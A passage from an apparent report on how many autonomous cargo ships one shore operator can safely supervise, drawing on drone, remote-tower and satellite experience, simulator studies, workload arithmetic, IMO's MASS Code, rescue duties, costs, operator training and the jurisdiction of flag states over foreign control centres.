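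Cummings and Mitchell tested their version in a simulator in which one person supervised four drones attacking air defences. The drones flew their planned routes automatically. The operator changed the plans when something unexpected happened and, at lower levels of automation, also armed and fired the weapons. Including waiting times reduced the estimates of how many drones one person could control by up to 67 per cent, and loss of situational awareness caused most of the waiting. The estimate fell by 36 per cent even for a highly automated system in which operators only handled exceptions.

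This suggests that automation shortens the operator's queue but does not solve the problem of noticing when a vehicle needs attention, much as Bainbridge warned. Cummings and Mitchell describe their formula as an upper limit, not a forecast, so an owner should not treat even the lower figure as a target.

### When two ships need help at once

Both formulas use averages, so they don't account for several ships needing attention at the same time. An operator who is idle for most of a shift can still face two emergencies at once.

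Suppose operators work in shifts around the clock, with one at a time supervising the same six ships. Each ship needs the operator's full attention 2 per cent of the time, and problems on one ship occur independently of problems on the others. On average, the operator is fully occupied at most 12 per cent of the time, far below the 70 per cent limit.

The chance that none of the six needs help at a given moment is 0.98 multiplied by itself six times, or 88.58 per cent. The chance that exactly one does is 6 × 0.02 × 0.98⁵, or 10.85 per cent. For the remaining 0.57 per cent of the time, about 50 hours a year, two or more ships need full attention at once. If each problem lasts an hour, then about twice a week a second ship needs help while the operator is busy with another.

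With three ships, the overlap is about 10 hours a year. This is a fifth of the overlap with six ships, because overlaps depend on the number of pairs, which falls from 15 to three.

Ships near each other also share the same weather, so a storm or fog can disturb sensors, slow traffic and strain engines for several ships on the same day. Suppose bad weather covers the whole fleet 5 per cent of the time, and each ship then needs full attention for a fifth of the time. If each ship needs full attention only about 1 per cent of the time in good weather, the yearly average is still 2 per cent.

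| Ships per operator | Average demand on the operator | Hours a year when two or more ships need full attention, if their problems are independent | The same, if the ships share bad weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 4 | 18 |
| 3 | 6% | 10 | 48 |
| 6 | 12% | 50 | 164 |
| 10 | 20% | 142 | 313 |

Three ships in the same weather overlap about as much as six ships in different weather. The hours are only an illustration because the percentages are invented, but an owner can replace the percentages with figures from the ships' logs. The table also suggests that giving each operator ships in different seas would be a cheap precaution, but an operator with one ship in the North Sea and another off Singapore has to know both places.

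In *The MASS Code*, Ramidi (2026) reaches the same conclusion without the arithmetic. A ship-to-operator ratio that looks efficient on an ordinary day may become unsafe when weather, traffic and technical faults affect several ships at once. Ramidi therefore wants companies to base staffing on a credible worst case instead of the average workload. On the figures above, the average would justify many more than six ships per operator, but a worst-case calculation would start with how many ships a single storm could disturb.

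### One pilot and four Predators

In the mid-2000s, the United States Air Force developed a ground station called Multi-Aircraft Control, from which one pilot could fly up to four Predators at once. Testers flew two aircraft at once over southern Nevada on 12 and 13 September and four on the next two days, according to DefenceTalk.

However, each Predator still had its own sensor operator, so the new station reduced the usual crew for four aircraft from eight people (four pilots and four sensor operators) to five. That is a useful reduction, but proportionally much smaller than the cut from four pilots to one. A shipowner who puts six ships under one navigator should likewise count the engineers, technicians and anyone else who still has to attend to each ship separately.

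The Air Force had good reason to try having one pilot control several aircraft. *Architecture Based Workload Analysis of UAS Multi-Aircraft Control* (McGrogan and Schneider, 2011), a master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, reports that the number of round-the-clock patrols by Predators and Reapers grew by 660 per cent between 2004 and 2009, faster than the service could train pilots. McGrogan and Schneider also found that nobody had rigorously analysed what would limit a pilot with several aircraft, and they built a computer model of the work.

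The model covers pilot tasks such as flying to a target, watching it, launching a strike, talking on the radio and handling an emergency. Each task adds to a workload score, which rises further when tasks overlap and compete for the same ability. The researchers used comments from serving pilots to check the model and set a threshold of 60, above which a pilot's performance might suffer over a long period.

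With one or two aircraft on quiet missions, the score was below 25 for 91 per cent of the time and never reached the threshold. Conflicts between tasks increased rapidly from three aircraft onwards. With four aircraft, the pilot was above the threshold 21 per cent of the time even when the missions were quiet, equivalent to about two and a half hours of a 12-hour shift. When something happened on one of the missions, the score regularly passed 100.

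The results come from a model, and the threshold is based on pilots' opinions, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern. The operator had plenty of spare capacity with one or two aircraft, but the third and fourth used it up quickly. A shipowner therefore cannot conclude that four ships will be only twice as much work as two, even if a watch with two is easy.

Much of the overload came from communication, and McGrogan and Schneider recommended finding ways to reduce it. Ship operators have the same problem, because each ship receives calls from ports, traffic centres, pilots and other ships. Better automation doesn't shorten these calls, and a traffic controller who asks about a ship's intentions expects an immediate answer. Automatic replies to routine questions might help an operator with several ships more than better steering would.

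In a later Air Force test, a single crew controlled three Reapers at once. Like the Nevada flights, the test showed that the controls work and that a prepared crew can use them for the length of a test. It could not show what would happen if one aircraft developed a fault in the tenth hour of an ordinary night shift.

### Delivery drones, airport towers and satellites

Civil operators have gone further than the air force in having one person supervise several vehicles. Drone delivery companies depend on this, because a pilot for each parcel would cost more than a van driver. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024) is a first assessment of the workload and situational awareness of pilots at the delivery company Wing, and provides a baseline for comparing later changes in the operation.

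The US aviation regulator, the FAA, had already asked ASSURE, a group of universities that does research for it, what proficiency it should require of a pilot in charge of several drones. ASSURE reviewed the literature in 2021 and reported again in 2022. The question is sensible because people differ a great deal, as the boredom experiment by Mastracchio and colleagues showed. A centre could therefore license each operator for a certain number of ships, starting with one and adding more after simulator tests.

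Remote airport towers face a problem closer to that of ships, because other people's vehicles depend on them. Sweden opened the first in 2015, when controllers in Sundsvall began using cameras and screens to handle flights in the town of Örnsköldsvik. Norway has since connected several small airports to one centre in Bodø. Jung and colleagues include DTT, a European project that designed a control room for remote towers and studied it in real-time simulations.

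Putting the controllers for several airports in one centre is fairly simple, and lets them share breaks, night shifts and technicians. Giving one controller several airports at once is harder, because aircraft may land at two of them at the same time. But small airports have few flights, and the controller knows in advance when most of them will arrive. The centre can move an airport to another desk before a busy hour, and a controller can ask an approaching aircraft to circle for a few minutes.

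Ship operators can use the same method for the work they can foresee. Port approaches, straits and pilot boardings are on the voyage plan, so a planner ashore can schedule one operator's ships to reach them at different times. Delaying a ship by an hour costs little compared with employing an extra operator. This scheduling removes many overlaps, but not those caused by an engine fault or a fishing fleet in an unexpected place.

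One operator can supervise more satellites than any other kind of vehicle. SpaceX's Starlink network has thousands of satellites, which plan their own manoeuvres to avoid debris and other spacecraft. If a satellite can work for 24 hours without attention (its neglect time) and then needs 5 minutes, the basic formula gives 289 satellites per operator. Neglect also does little harm. A satellite in safe mode can usually wait for the morning shift while the network routes traffic around it, and one that fails completely in a low orbit eventually falls and burns up. A company with thousands of nearly identical satellites can tolerate losing a few, but a shipowner cannot treat cargo ships the same way.

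### Experiments with ships

Two experiments have directly compared operators supervising one ship with operators supervising several. The larger one comes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), which runs a laboratory for remote operations called the Shore Control Lab.

In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) put 32 navigators and gamers in a simulator. The participants supervised either one or three vessels and watched passively for 5 or 30 minutes before anything happened. They then had 20 or 60 seconds to act, with or without decision-support software.

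Each participant had to step in twice. The first time, the automation detected a critical event and handed over control. The second time, the participant had to notice the event and take control without being asked. They performed worse with three vessels than with one, and when they had less time or no decision software. Longer monitoring affected how bored they were but made only a minor difference to their performance. Neither the navigators nor the gamers did better overall.

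The researchers varied five conditions, each with two settings. This gives 32 possible combinations, the same as the number of participants. The experiment therefore measures the effect of each condition alone better than it measures combined effects, such as whether good software can make up for the burden of two extra ships. The researchers also did not test two ships, and participants kept watch for only half an hour.

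The time limits were also tight. A ship at 12 knots travels about 120 metres in 20 seconds, so the test resembles a ferry in a harbour more than a cargo ship in open water. According to evidence collected by Christensen and colleagues, an operator needs more than 20 seconds to take over a single vessel even in a simple situation. Some participants therefore had little chance of doing well, however many ships they supervised. The useful result is that extra ships affected performance beyond the effect of the time pressure.

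Arholm (2019), in *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, compared the supervision of one, three and six vessels in a smaller experiment at MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute. The 13 participants, who had some navigation experience, each worked through four simulated scenarios, three of them with an incident. Those supervising three or six vessels reported a heavier workload and poorer situational awareness than those supervising one. Arholm concluded that MARIN's first control room could support an operator supervising no more than one vessel.

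Each group had only four or five people, and they rated their own awareness, which can differ from what they noticed. The control room was also a first version, and Arholm recommended improvements. The experiment can't establish that three ships are too many for a good centre, but its result agrees with the Norwegian one, even though the two studies used different equipment and participants.

MUNIN's figure of six is less well supported. Arholm notes that the project's report does not explain how it arrived at six ships or tested the routine for watching them, and that it describes the results as inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues say that present displays make it hard to monitor even one uncrewed vessel effectively. If so, the limits found in experiments with several ships partly reflect poor displays and could rise as displays improve.

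In a newer review of the field, Christensen and colleagues found that most centres still have one operator for each vessel. They knew of no published demonstration in which one operator supervised several vessels robustly and with acceptable performance in realistic conditions.

Their own proposal is meant to give the operator more time. When something unusual appears, a vision-language model (an AI system that interprets pictures and text together) analyses the camera image and either holds the vessel's position or picks a cautious manoeuvre from a set that other software has already checked for clear water. The operator can override it at any moment with a joystick. On 40 harbour scenes, models that answered in less than 10 seconds showed most of the understanding of slower, more capable ones. In scenes with a fire, the system kept the vessel further away than simple rules based on distance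 alone did.

A trial on the water also covered the whole sequence, from the alert to the operator taking control, but with only one vessel. If the method proves reliable, it will make waiting less dangerous for a ship whose operator is busy elsewhere, though it will not shorten the time an operator needs to understand a problem. In the example, this waiting reduced the number of ships one operator could supervise from ten to four.

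### Sharing ships between crews

The European research project SEAMLESS has a plan for when one crew is overloaded. In normal conditions, the crew ashore sees only the most important information about each ship, so several ships fit on the screens. If one ship runs into difficulty, the system alerts the crew and rearranges the screens to show that ship in detail, with the same overview that operators now have of the uncrewed survey vessel Reach Remote 1. If several ships have problems at the same time, another crew takes over responsibility for some of them, according to Krogness.

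*Intelligent Operator Support Concepts for Shore Control Centers* (2022), a paper from the European project MOSES, describes a similar arrangement in which a group of operators shares a group of ships and nobody tries to watch all of them in parallel. It proposes that software continuously assess the risk to each ship, so that an operator can start rebuilding situational awareness before a problem becomes urgent. The display then reveals details step by step, so the operator does not have to absorb everything at once.

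Letting operators share ships can greatly reduce waiting without extra staff. For example, two operators might each supervise six ships, with each ship needing full attention 2 per cent of the time, independently of the others. If the operators can't help each other, at least one ship is waiting for a total of about 99 hours a year. If either operator can take any ship, a ship waits only when three or more need help at once, which happens for about 13 hours a year, a reduction of almost nine-tenths.

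The benefit is much smaller when all 12 ships share bad weather. With the same storms as in the table, waiting falls only from about 277 hours to 195, because both operators are busy on the same days. A second crew in the same room, with ships on the same route, is therefore a weak reserve. The reserve should look after ships in another part of the world, or have no ships of its own in bad weather.

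The calculation also assumes that the second operator can take over instantly. But the second crew starts without any knowledge of the ship, like the captain in MUNIN's simulator trial, and the first crew must interrupt its work on the emergency to brief them. If a crew has to pass on a ship, it is often better to keep the one in trouble, which it already understands, and hand over those sailing normally. Those ships are quicker to explain, and a mistake in handing them over is less serious.

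MARIN has since tested a team instead of a single operator. Over two days, 12 naval professionals used linked simulators to operate a future frigate and four uncrewed vessels on a voyage across the Mediterranean. They worked from separate locations, including a support room on the ship and a shore control centre, and spoke over headsets. They tried two ways of dividing the work while dealing with unexpected events. Shipping companies need to run similar experiments with merchant crews, because they would hand ships between teams long before they let one person supervise six.

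### Adding a ship under the MASS Code

If a government approved a centre and its operators to control one ship, it may need to review the assumptions behind that approval when the company adds a second. IMO's MASS Code uses this case as an example. The company has to repeat the part of the risk assessment that the change affects, and the government decides how much work that involves.

A second ship adds to the operator's workload even if it is identical to the first and its equipment works perfectly. The operator has to divide attention between the ships and may have to choose which one to help. A government that looked only at the new ship would miss the effect on the first.

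A centre that operates several ships also needs a separate document for each ship stating the minimum number of people required. On their own, these documents could allow the company to count the same operator for every ship, so IMO also requires a master plan that covers watchkeeping and other tasks across all the ships. When governments set the minimum staff, they must consider fallback states and emergencies as well as normal operation, which is close to what Ramidi asks for.

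Every government that has issued one of the staffing documents must approve the master plan. A centre with ships registered in five countries would need five approvals, and a sixth if it added a ship registered in another country. The governments might not agree on how many ships one operator can handle.

The certificates also restrict a plan like that of SEAMLESS. A crew in the same centre can take over a ship if the master plan provides for it. A crew in another centre can do so only if that centre has its own certificate for the ship, and changing a ship's list of approved centres can lead to a new survey. MUNIN had suggested a chain of centres around the world, each working only in daylight. This would spare operators the night shifts that exhausted the drone crews, but before the voyage the owner would have to arrange a certificate for every centre that might receive the ship.

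## Where a ship differs from a platform, a drone or a spacecraft

Remote operators in other industries mostly control equipment that is kept clear of other traffic or has little around it. Norwegian platforms have a 500-metre zone around them, air traffic controllers can keep other aircraft away from a drone that loses its link, and a spacecraft has very little to collide with. But a cargo ship sails among fishing boats, ferries and yachts whose crews make their own decisions. Its master has a legal duty to rescue people in distress, no mechanic can reach it in mid-ocean, and it has to earn more than it costs to run.

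### Sharing the sea with crewed ships

Ships avoid each other by following the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea of 1972, known as COLREG. When the courses of two engine-driven ships cross, for example, the ship that has the other on its starboard side must give way, and the other keeps its course and speed. If the ship that should give way does nothing, the other may manoeuvre, and it must do so once the give-way ship can no longer prevent a collision alone. The regulations give no distance for either moment and leave this to the navigator, who must also take any precaution that "the ordinary practice of seamen" may require.

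IMO applies the same regulations to autonomous and conventional ships and gives autonomous ships no privilege, so an owner can't expect other ships to keep clear just because nobody is on board. An autonomous ship's navigation system must act in good time and must not avoid one collision by creating another intolerable risk. A ship that cannot manoeuvre may show the signals of a vessel "not under command", like any disabled ship, but it must not show them for a whole voyage as a precaution.

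COLREG also requires a lookout by sight and hearing. According to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships*, the MASS Code has no specific standard for interpreting sound signals and radio calls, and most autonomous navigation systems cannot yet interpret them. A fishing skipper might radio that the boat's net stretches a mile astern, which no radar would show. A remote operator can listen and answer through the ship's radio while the link works. If the link fails, the ship may have to get through traffic without understanding the signals and calls it receives.

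Even with a good link, an operator sees distances differently on a screen. In *Marine Guidance Note 703*, the UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency says it wants operators of small uncrewed workboats to learn how a camera lookout affects their depth perception.

If an autonomous ship is in a collision, a court may struggle to decide who was at fault. The law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Act now, not later* points out that COLREG assumes that a master is exercising seamanship, and that the MASS Code does not settle liability. If the software held its course for a minute longer than a good navigator would have, the court would have to decide whether the fault lay with the master who did not override the software, the company that approved it or the programmer who set the limit.

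Navigators on the bridge also misjudge situations. *Developing Human-Autonomy Teaming Strategies for Maritime Cyber Security Resilience* (Palbar Misas, Tam and Jones) describes a 2015 collision between a car carrier and a ferry in the River Humber. The view from the bridge gave a pilot a false impression of the ship's direction of travel, and the pilot took the wrong action. The same illusion could mislead an operator watching a camera picture, but it would not affect software that calculates tracks from radar.

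The *Suzaku* trial in Japan shows that software can handle a great deal of ordinary traffic, but not how it would handle the rare encounter in which a good navigator would depart from the usual manoeuvre. A better test would replay recordings of such encounters and compare the software's choices with what experienced masters would do.

### A master who may be ashore

A ship's master has more authority than an operator in an oil company's control room. In British waters and on British ships, for example, the owner of a small uncrewed workboat must not stop the master from making a decision the master considers necessary for safety, according to the MCA. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) requires every ship to be in the charge of a qualified master and officers.

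Governments disagreed about whether a ship's master could work ashore. IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2024) records one delegation's view that the master's overriding authority implied being on board. Others saw difficulties if the link failed while the master was ashore and people were on the ship. One suggestion was to let someone on board with a master's qualifications take command until the link returned, but some delegates thought qualifications alone would not be enough. The group agreed that a master may delegate tasks but not overriding authority and responsibility.

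In the final Code, IMO made it clear who is in charge by requiring the master to be on board whenever anyone else is. This can be expensive. If two technicians spend an afternoon repairing a pump, a master has to come with them and take command, even if the ship is at anchor and the work is simple.

Command of an uncrewed ship may change very often. The MCA requires the master of a small uncrewed workboat to be at the centre and to hand over formally at the end of each shift. If a cargo ship followed the same rule with 12-hour shifts, a two-week crossing would have 28 shifts and 27 changes of command. Some IMO delegates worried that such frequent changes would make it harder for masters to carry out their responsibilities, although ferry companies commonly work this way.

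Ferry masters return to the same ship and short route, so they need little time to catch up. Flight directors in Houston also worked in shifts, but the commander of an Apollo spacecraft stayed with it from launch to splashdown. Nobody stays with an uncrewed ship for the whole voyage. A company could preserve some continuity by giving each ship a small, fixed group of masters who follow it from port to port.

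A named master can still be unable to do the job. In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, Leite Neves da Luz calls this a "capability gap", in which the master has the responsibility but lacks the information, time, authority or means to act on it. A master who cannot tell why the software is proposing a turn, or who gets the alert 30 seconds before a collision, is formally in command but cannot exercise that command. Leite Neves da Luz also wants investigators to be able to establish afterwards whether the master could have intervened. IMO requires ships and centres to keep their data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct remote commands and automated decisions.

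There is a good case for a master ashore, who can sleep at home after a shift, ask an engineer in the same room and work without being seasick. UNCLOS does not require a master to stand on a bridge, and Leite Neves da Luz argues that what matters under it is whether the arrangement produces qualified and effective control. To test this, Leite Neves da Luz proposes that IMO collect data on near misses and failed attempts to override the automation, because voyages without accidents reveal less about where control breaks down.

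The MASS Code sets no maximum number of ships per master. IMO's working groups had supported one master for several ships in principle, but had not discussed when it would be safe. The draft *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025), which the Council of the EU circulated, proposed leaving the question to the experience-building phase. It came from Germany, the Netherlands, Spain, the United Kingdom and three maritime organisations. Until IMO decides, each government must decide for itself.

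### Rescue with nobody on board

In spring 2026, the car carrier *Autosun* answered a mayday from a sailing boat taking on water in a 3 to 4 metre swell in the Bay of Biscay. The crew turned the 140-metre ship so that its hull sheltered the boat, rigged a ladder at the door that harbour pilots use, and brought four people aboard within minutes. They gave the survivors a short medical check before a French helicopter flew them ashore (The Maritime Executive, *Four People Rescued by Vehicle Carrier Transiting the Bay of Biscay*, 2026).

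A remote operator could have brought an uncrewed ship to the boat, used the ship to shelter it and stayed in touch with the coastguard. The ladder would have needed a mechanism to lower it, and nobody would have been aboard to throw a line, help an exhausted person up the side or treat an injury.

Governments can't easily excuse uncrewed ships from helping people in danger at sea, because UNCLOS obliges every state to require its ships' masters to do so. *Autosun* was typical in being a merchant ship that happened to be nearby. According to the International Maritime Rescue Federation (IMRF), rescue services normally ask the nearest vessel to help, and many sea areas have few dedicated rescue vessels. The federation therefore wants uncrewed ships to remain under the same duty.

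The duty to help people in distress at sea has appeared in successive conventions for more than a century, according to *(No) Help in Sight*, a legal paper on uncrewed ships. The paper cites an Italian regional court that considered the duty so fundamental that two states could not agree to set it aside between themselves. One court does not settle international law, but its view suggests that governments would struggle to agree on an exemption.

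MarineLink's *Autonomous Ships Must Have Search and Rescue Capabilities* (2025) reported that IMO's safety committee decided in June 2025 that uncrewed ships should be able to assist people in distress. The adopted Code therefore requires each ship to have a rescue plan and equipment that people can use safely without help from a crew. The ship must accommodate survivors until they can reach a place of safety, and give them information and a way to talk to the centre. IMO does not say how many people the ship must be able to shelter or for how long. Owners who hoped to save money by leaving out cabins, heating and drinking water will still have to provide some of them.

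The Code says the master should be on board whenever anyone else is, which fits badly with these requirements. If a sailor climbs from a sinking yacht onto an uncrewed ship in mid-Atlantic, the sailor becomes a person on board, but the master cannot get there. Under the rescue chapter, survivors are expected to communicate with the centre, so governments will probably not apply the rule to them. IMO could remove the doubt by adding an exception before the Code becomes binding.

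An uncrewed vessel has already rescued people at sea. On 8 June 2026, a US Army helicopter came down in the sea off Oman after an Iranian drone hit it. The US Navy sent a Corsair, a 24-foot uncrewed boat guided by human operators, which picked up both soldiers within two hours. SlashGear's *How A High-Tech Boat Rescued Downed US Troops Overseas With No Crew* called it the first such rescue by an autonomous surface vessel.

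The Corsair sits low in the water, so a swimmer can board it far more easily than a cargo ship, whose side may be 10 metres high. A cargo ship could carry a small rescue boat of this kind and launch it remotely, though launching in a swell is difficult even with a trained crew. The legal duty to help also has limits, since a master must go to people in distress only where this may reasonably be expected, as Leite Neves da Luz notes. An uncrewed ship that cannot take people aboard can still help them by sheltering their life raft from the waves and reporting the raft's position.

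### Repairs and fires in mid-ocean

Maintenance seems at first easier on an uncrewed ship than on an uncrewed platform. Statoil planned to leave Valemon empty for 28 days at a time, and Aker BP expects to send a maintenance crew to Munin only once a year. A ship crossing an ocean may spend only two weeks with nobody aboard before reaching a port with plenty of mechanics.

However, the oil companies achieved these intervals partly by simplifying their equipment. A platform that has shut down can also wait for the repair team, whereas a ship drifts if its engine stops. A large cargo ship typically has one main engine driving one propeller, and its engineers clean filters, replace worn parts and repair leaks during the voyage. Without engineers on board, the owner has to do all this work in port, where every extra day delays the cargo.

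IMO requires qualified people to be available, on board or remotely, to find the cause of a fault and correct it. An engineer ashore can start a spare pump or reduce the engine's speed but can't replace a burst pipe. The ship's machinery must therefore include backups and keep working if the link to shore fails.

A backup propulsion system could greatly reduce the number of uncrewed ships left adrift. Suppose a ship's propulsion fails on average once in every two years of sailing in a way that only a person on board could repair. The chance of such a failure on a 14-day crossing is about 1.9 per cent, so a company whose uncrewed ships make 1,000 crossings a year would have about 19 ships adrift each year. If each ship had two completely independent propulsion systems, each with that failure rate, both would fail on the same crossing about once in three years across the whole fleet.

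The failure rate is invented, but the comparison explains why owners of uncrewed ships may have to pay for a second engine. The comparison also depends on the two systems being independent. Contaminated fuel in a shared tank could stop both engines on the same day, so the second engine needs its own fuel supply. IMO therefore wants the risk assessment to cover events that affect several systems at once, as well as single failures.

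Space agencies also operate machines that nobody can repair. They install spares, as NASA did on Mars Odyssey, and accept that some missions will end early, as MAVEN's did. A well-insured shipowner might accept the financial loss too. But a drifting cargo ship can hit another ship or spill fuel on a coast, while a dead spacecraft around Mars threatens almost nobody.

Fire is harder to deal with than a breakdown because it spreads while the owner looks for help. On a crewed ship, someone goes to look when the alarm sounds, and the crew can close doors, cool the surrounding walls with hoses and watch for the fire to restart. IMO replaces this check with a separate means of confirming the fire, such as a camera in a room with a smoke detector. Operators must also be able to monitor smoke and temperature in neighbouring spaces and control each extinguishing system individually.

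After a fire in a compartment essential for controlling the ship, the ship must remain under control or enter a fallback state. A fire elsewhere should not cause a loss of control or a fallback state. To comply, an owner would have to avoid running all the control cables through one space.

An empty ship is easier to protect from fire in one respect. Many engine rooms have a system that floods them with carbon dioxide, which puts out fires but also suffocates people. Officers on a crewed ship have to account for everyone before they release the gas, and the fire grows in the meantime. With nobody on board, the operator can release it as soon as a camera confirms the fire.

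The gas works only in a closed space, though, so it would not help with a burning container on deck. The fire can also start again if air gets in before the metal has cooled. IMO requires owners to ensure that outside firefighters can communicate with the ship and its centre, but in mid-ocean those firefighters may be days away. If fire destroys an uncrewed ship, at least no crew die with it.

### What a shore crew costs

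Governments pay for many people per spacecraft or drone because they want the mission done, but a shipowner will keep an ordinary crew if a remote centre costs more.

The example below compares the two for a fleet of 30 cargo ships. It assumes that each ship would otherwise have 20 people on board, and that the owner would employ 30 per ship to allow for leave. The centre has one operator for a given number of ships, plus a supervisor, an engineer and a captain, as in MUNIN's plan. Each seat takes seven people to fill around the clock, as at Valemon. Many cargo ships have crews from countries with lower wages than those where companies have built centres, so the example assumes that one person ashore costs as much as three seafarers.

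| Ships per operator | Seats in the centre | People employed ashore | Shore cost per ship, in seafarers' wages | Saving per ship, in seafarers' wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 231 | 23 | 7 |
| 2 | 18 | 126 | 13 | 17 |
| 3 | 13 | 91 | 9 | 21 |
| 6 | 8 | 56 | 6 | 24 |

Giving each ship its own operator saves only seven of 30 wages, and the owner still has to pay for boarding teams, satellite links, backup machinery and more work in port. This supports Håvard Nordahl's argument that one crew must oversee several cargo ships. But most of the saving comes from adding the second and third ships. Going from three ships to six saves only three or four more wages per ship, too little to justify the extra risk that two ships will need help at once.

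The rules on masters could change the result considerably. The example has one master for all 30 ships. If governments allowed each master only three, the centre would need ten masters on duty instead of one, and with three ships per operator the saving would fall from 21 wages to about 15. A company could avoid this by employing operators qualified as masters, who would both watch and command the ships.

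The figures are assumptions, which an owner could replace with those of a real fleet. They leave out some benefits. A ship without cabins has more room for cargo and uses less power, and a shortage of officers could make crews more expensive. But the ship still needs somewhere to shelter survivors, and a small fleet would have to spread the cost of a captain, a supervisor and an engineer over fewer ships.

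Companies are meanwhile investing where savings are easier to find. In August 2026, MarineLink's *Autonomy Offshore* reported that the consultancy Intelatus Global Partners had counted 825 designs and prototypes for uncrewed and autonomous vessels, including underwater ones, from more than 300 companies. It described small survey and inspection craft as the immediate market, and ocean-going cargo ships as a longer-term challenge.

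Even in this market, somebody has to finance the vessels, centres, software and maintenance. Some companies keep ownership of the boat, bear these costs themselves and charge customers for the finished inspection. They need a good operating record to win the trust of customers and insurers.

### Who may become a remote operator

The cost of a centre depends on whom it may employ. The international standard for seafarers, the 1978 convention on training, certification and watchkeeping (STCW), requires time at sea as well as courses and examinations. Requiring every operator to meet it therefore limits recruitment mainly to people with a career on ships.

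The MASS Code is not entirely clear about the qualifications remote operators need. In one place, IMO says that they should be qualified to at least the level STCW requires and should also train in remote operations. In another, it says that governments "may" consider STCW's training and watchkeeping standards for roles in a remote operations centre. *Maritime Safety at the IMO*, from the Nautical Institute, an organisation for maritime professionals, highlighted the second passage and described it as a decision for now.

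The draft by Germany, the United Kingdom and others was stricter. In the text circulated by the Council of the EU, operators who keep a watch would have needed the convention's qualifications "as if they were seafarers serving on board a seagoing ship". The adopted wording specifies an equivalent level, which may let a government accept another way of reaching it.

#### The British pilot scheme

The United Kingdom has worked out in more detail what additional training might involve. The MCA's *Remote Operator Training and Certification Pilot Framework* (2025) announced a voluntary scheme in June 2025 for people who stand watch over uncrewed vessels shorter than 24 metres and below 500 gross tonnage. Candidates must already hold a maritime certificate, for example as a ship's officer, a workboat skipper or a senior officer on a fishing vessel.

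The MCA's *Remote Operator Training Descriptor* (2025) sets out a programme that starts with a course of at least 40 hours. Candidates then keep watch in a real centre for at least 120 hours over 15 days or more, while an experienced operator assesses them. A second course of at least 40 hours prepares them for management. The whole programme can take as little as 200 hours, or five ordinary working weeks, because the candidates already know how to navigate.

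MCA's *Remote Operator Certification Framework* (2025) requires operators to work at least 400 hours on at least 50 days within five years, and take a refresher course, to keep their certificate. That averages ten eight-hour days a year, which is low for a job in which people lose skills they do not use, especially as an operator may watch an autonomous ship for eight hours without steering it. Counting takeovers and simulator exercises as well as hours would give a better idea of whether someone is still in practice.

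Training companies have begun to offer such courses. Ocean News' *SeaBot Maritime Advances Safe and Compliant Remote Operations*, based on a company announcement, reported that the British authorities had recognised SeaBot's course in Plymouth under their guidance for small workboats.

#### Does an operator need to have been to sea?

Halog and Margat (2025), in *Exercising Flag State Jurisdiction over Land-Based Remote Operation Centres*, draw on earlier research for the view that a person who only supervises an autonomous ship need not qualify as a seafarer. They add that a qualified seafarer should always be able to take control. A centre could then employ many supervisors and a few experienced navigators, but the supervisors would have to recognise when to call a navigator. MUNIN's simulator trial showed how a call can come too late even when the operator is a trained mariner.

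In the Norwegian experiment by Veitch and colleagues, gamers did as well overall as navigators, which offers some support for a wider choice of recruits. However, the test was short and covered only a small part of what an operator does. The US Air Force has gone further and since about 2010 has trained some people directly as drone pilots, without first teaching them to fly crewed military aircraft. Their training does include flying, though, and they have an aircraft to control for the whole shift.

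The argument for sea experience is strongest when the data are wrong. Palbar Misas and colleagues, who interviewed 76 people in the field, point out that remote operators may have no one on board to confirm what has happened or take manual control during a cyberattack. An operator who has steered a loaded ship in a following sea may notice that the movement on the screen does not match the reported weather, because they have more to compare it with than someone who has learned only from displays.

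EMSA proposes that anyone training as a remote navigator or remote engineer must hold a seafarer's certificate, but it proposes a different entry requirement for system administrators. This seems sensible because administrators look after the automation. For navigators, a shipping company could follow Aker BP's plan for training new operators at Ivar Aasen and send recruits to sea on the ships they will later supervise.

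The British scheme can't settle the question, because everyone who completes it already has a maritime certificate. Governments would learn more from a trial in which some trainees have been to sea and others have not, provided it lasts for months and includes faulty data, bad weather and long quiet watches.

### A centre in another country

Owners may want to put a centre where qualified people are cheaper or where it is daytime when the ship needs attention. The centre may then be outside the ship's flag state, the country that registers the ship. The three older industries offer little guidance on this arrangement. Norway's regulator could inspect both Ivar Aasen and its control room in Trondheim, and the US government owns both its drones and the stations that control them.

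UNCLOS requires a flag state to "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over its ships, including their masters, officers and crews. Halog and Margat argue that this duty does not give the state authority over a remote operations centre abroad, because the relevant part of the convention applies at sea, a building on land is not a ship, and the people who work in it are not a ship's crew. They acknowledge that most scholars define "crew" more broadly, since the operators do much of a crew's work.

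Even on the broader reading, the flag state can write rules for a foreign centre but would have trouble enforcing them, because international law does not allow it to send inspectors or police there without the host country's consent. If the host refused, the flag state could not inspect the centre, question its staff after an accident or remove an unqualified operator. Halog and Margat conclude that a flag state in this position could not meet its obligations and would therefore not be permitted to register the ship.

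Governments have taken a more relaxed view. According to IMO, its Legal Committee identified no specific legal obstacle to foreign centres and supported using the existing system for shipping companies as a model. Under that system, a company can be based abroad while the flag state, or an organisation or government acting for it, checks its safety management. The committee recognised that the flag state and the country hosting the centre would need suitable arrangements with each other.

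Halog and Margat object to the comparison because when a shipping company is based abroad, the people who steer its ship are still on board, under the flag state's authority. With a foreign centre, they are abroad too. An agreement between the flag state and the host country would help, but the host could withdraw its consent, and the flag state would then have to wait for a legal remedy while the ship was at sea. If the flag state left all the supervision to the host, it would have little connection with the ship beyond registration.

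The Comité Maritime International, an association of maritime lawyers, asked 12 states about the problem. Some saw no legal or practical obstacle, while others mentioned conflicting laws and difficulties of enforcement.

A flag state may have more power in practice than described above. It can withdraw a centre's certificate for a ship without entering the building, and must then review the ship's own certificate and any others it has issued to the centre. The Code also allows a company that runs centres to have its own safety management system, which the flag state must find satisfactory. The company would lose its customers if it lost its certificates, so it has a strong reason to let inspectors in.

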